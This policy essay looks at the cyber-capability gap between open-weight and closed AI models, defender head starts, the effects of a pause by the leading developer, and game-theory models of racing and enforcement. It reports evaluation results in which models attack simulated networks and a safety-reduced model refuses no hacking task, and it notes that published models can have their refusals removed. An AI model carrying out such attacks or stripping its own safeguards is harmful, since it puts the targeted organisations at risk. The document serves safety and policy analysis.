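| Short tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short tasks, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated networks, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| New simulated networks, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

AISI considers the July result on networks weaker evidence than the result on short tasks, because it tested models on fewer networks than tasks. Other testers found similar gaps. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found a gap of that length, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

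The newest result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. The gap had broadly held, but the models anyone could download had become much more capable. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so either model could be considerably better than the other.

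Neither model broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two closed OpenAI models had already done so. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they succeeded in every completed run, with their safeguards off. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

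These successes mean that attacks on weakly protected companies are becoming cheap, but not that a model could break into a well-run bank, because none of these networks had people defending them. Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Earlier, AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was worse at the attacks, but an attacker could make about 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

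Moonshot had reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release, but the model did not refuse any of AISI's tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it. Either the reduction did little to prevent attacks on whole networks, or the original model was even better at them.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can use the gap to give selected defenders a model first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to selected American organisations, according to Shen (2026) in the South China Morning Post. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that Anthropic also started an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software.

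Early access protects people only if the defenders finish their repairs in time. In Commey's model, defenders complete them at a rate μ, and the head start ends after τ years, when the model becomes public. The chance that a defender finishes before that and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. Commey's starting value for μ is 2.5 a year, so a repair takes 4.8 months on average. Suppose a rival's free release ends the head start after four to seven months, the gap AISI measured in July, and the attackers' rate through other routes is 0.95. A defender then has a 50% to 63% chance of finishing in time. For an organisation that takes two years on average, such as a hospital with old equipment, the chance is only 13% to 20%.

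A longer head start helps little if attackers are quick. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, so the defenders have an 11% chance of finishing first, whether the head start lasts a year or forever. The repairs people have installed would therefore be a more useful measure of a head start than its length in months.

Mythos Preview's head start lasted about seven months, if it ended when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests. The head start was shorter if it ended when Kimi K3 completed the hacking test The Last Ones in July, since Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April. But Kimi K3 was far less reliable than the best closed models, which completed the test in six or seven of ten attempts.

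Who gets access to a model also matters. If access is reserved for American organisations, a Kenyan bank benefits only when they repair software it also uses. Once a Chinese model is good enough, the bank can download it, but so can anyone who wants to attack the bank.

### What happens if the leader pauses

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up, though he opposes a general pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

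Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. A small effect is plausible even without a Chinese follower, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments and OpenAI and Google are continuing their work.

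Suppose instead that all the leading American companies slow down together, while a Chinese competitor seven months behind does not. A single six-week delay would cut their lead to about five and a half months. If the proposed wait delayed every new generation by 60 to 90 days, the lead would run out during the third or fourth generation.

A follower may slow down too if it relies on the leader's models, but only at certain points. Distillation helps it catch up with an existing model, and the leader's existing models don't disappear when training stops. Suppose a follower is six months behind. With a stronger model to learn from, it makes one month of progress per month, and without one it makes half as much. After the leader has paused training for a year, the follower's position would be:

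| Situation | Follower's position after a year |
|---|---|
| It does not need the leader's models | 6 months ahead |
| It needs them, and the leader keeps selling access | 3 months ahead |
| It needs them, and the leader cuts off access | Level |

A leader that wants a pause to last therefore has to protect its existing models as well as stop training new ones.

The evidence that Chinese developers depend on distillation is mixed. Z.ai's next flagship is late partly because distillation has become harder. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 was good at coding but weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer copying Claude's answers would get few about advanced hacking. But K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks only three months after K3. Moonshot attributes the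 improvement to much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. If so, Moonshot can make progress without copying answers, at least when it has enough chips, and a shortage of chips might slow it more than a lack of answers to copy.

A pause by the leader may limit misuse even if it gives up some of the lead. If followers find it much harder to pass the frontier than to approach it, a pause also delays the release of free models with the next set of hacking skills. The delay will be short if a follower can advance just as fast on its own.

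### When rivals would hold back without a treaty

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies would slow down out of self-interest, and suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. A company's profit rate in their model is

e^(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is greater than β. Racing raises capability by 1 per unit of time, and safety knowledge advances at a slower speed, g. A disaster, which can strike only while the more capable company is ahead of safety knowledge, ends both companies' profits.

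In the simplest case, the risk has a constant rate λ whenever the leader is past the safe level. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), companies that start even will race, because they gain more from faster growth than they lose from the danger. If λ is above (1 − g)α, both racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is, meaning that companies advance no faster than safety knowledge. Between these two thresholds, either racing or pacing can happen.

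With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, each company gets 0.40 per unit of its current profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both would prefer to pace. But a leader that is 0.1 ahead gets only 0.340 if it slows down and its rival never does. So before slowing down, the leader needs to believe that the rival will stop once it has caught up.

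If the leader does believe this, a close follower makes pausing more attractive. The leader's profit stops growing while it waits for the follower to catch up, and the wait is shorter when the gap is small. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, a leader that starts at the safe level and waits for a follower 0.1 behind gets 0.370, more than the 0.345 it gets from racing. If the follower is 0.5 behind, the leader gets only 0.337 by waiting, so it races.

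Competition from cheap models may also make pacing together easier, because companies lose less by it when they already compete away most of the profit from better models. If β, which measures how much a rival's progress hurts a company's profits, is 1.5 instead of 1, the lower threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also model a case where a company can hide its progress until it deploys an AI model. In their example, pacing breaks down if the company can hide its progress for more than 0.61 units of time, because it can then build a lead of about 0.3 before its rival reacts. Placing evaluators inside companies, as Amodei proposes, would shorten the time that progress stays hidden. However, the analysis covers only two companies, and a third that ignored the arrangement could cause it to fail.

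Roussel and colleagues are less reassuring about a close follower, because in their model the race between two states ends when one builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically useful work. A state can pause, which makes its AI safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The 15% is loosely based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe causes a loss of C, which can exceed anything the winner gains.

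There are four possible situations:

- **Harmony:** a catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause.
- **Preemption:** both race, most often when they are almost level.
- **Trust:** both pausing and both racing are stable, so each state's choice depends on what it expects from the other.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Subversion is the outcome that opponents of an American pause fear. To illustrate with invented odds, suppose the laggard has a 10% chance of winning if both pause and 30% if only the leader does, that W is 1, and that only the winner's precautions affect the risk. The laggard's expected payoff is 0.1 if it pauses and 0.3 × (0.85 − 0.15C) if it races, so it races unless C is above 3.4. If the loser keeps half the benefit, W is 0.5 and the laggard pauses once C is above 1.2. A lagging state that can still earn money and influence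 from cheap models therefore has less reason to race.

The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when a follower catches up. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the two companies then share a market and can coordinate their pace, while Roussel and colleagues assume that one competitor is about to win everything. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for AI. Roussel and colleagues also stress that a pause can be in every state's interest and still fail because no state can check that the others are keeping to it.

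### Checking and enforcing an agreement

Open weights make some of this checking easier, because anyone with enough computers can test a published model without the developer's permission. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, the way Moonshot hosted it limited them to a selection of tests. Publishing soon after training also shortens the time rivals spend guessing what a developer has. But rivals can't learn anything about the next model from a published one, and an agreement to slow down would mainly be about the next model.

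Inspectors could look for that next model in data centres. Training at the frontier takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide whether or not the developer plans to publish the result. An agreement could limit training runs and allow inspections of the largest sites. But the American and Chinese governments would each have to admit the other's inspectors, and it is hard to imagine either doing so.

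Enforcement is much harder once a model is public, because no government can recall the copies. Commey points out that neither American nor Chinese rules currently solve this problem. American chip controls can slow the training of a future model but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has finished, and Chinese rules for AI services do not apply to copies abroad.

People can also remove a published model's refusals or train it further for hacking. This takes far less computing than building the model did, so inspectors who watch only the largest data centres would miss it. Few people can run a model of K3's size themselves, so governments could ask hosting companies to watch for misuse. That would catch careless attackers, but not a criminal group with its own servers.

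An agreement would therefore have to cover the decision to publish. Beijing could carry out its side through its proposed licences for new open releases, if it stopped granting them automatically. It might want to restrict releases, because a model that can be used to attack American companies can also be used to attack Chinese ones. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego whom Shen quotes, expects that China may come to see the most capable open models as too dangerous to release. The United States also has a gap to close, because the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for hacking risk leave out open models, according to The Next Web.
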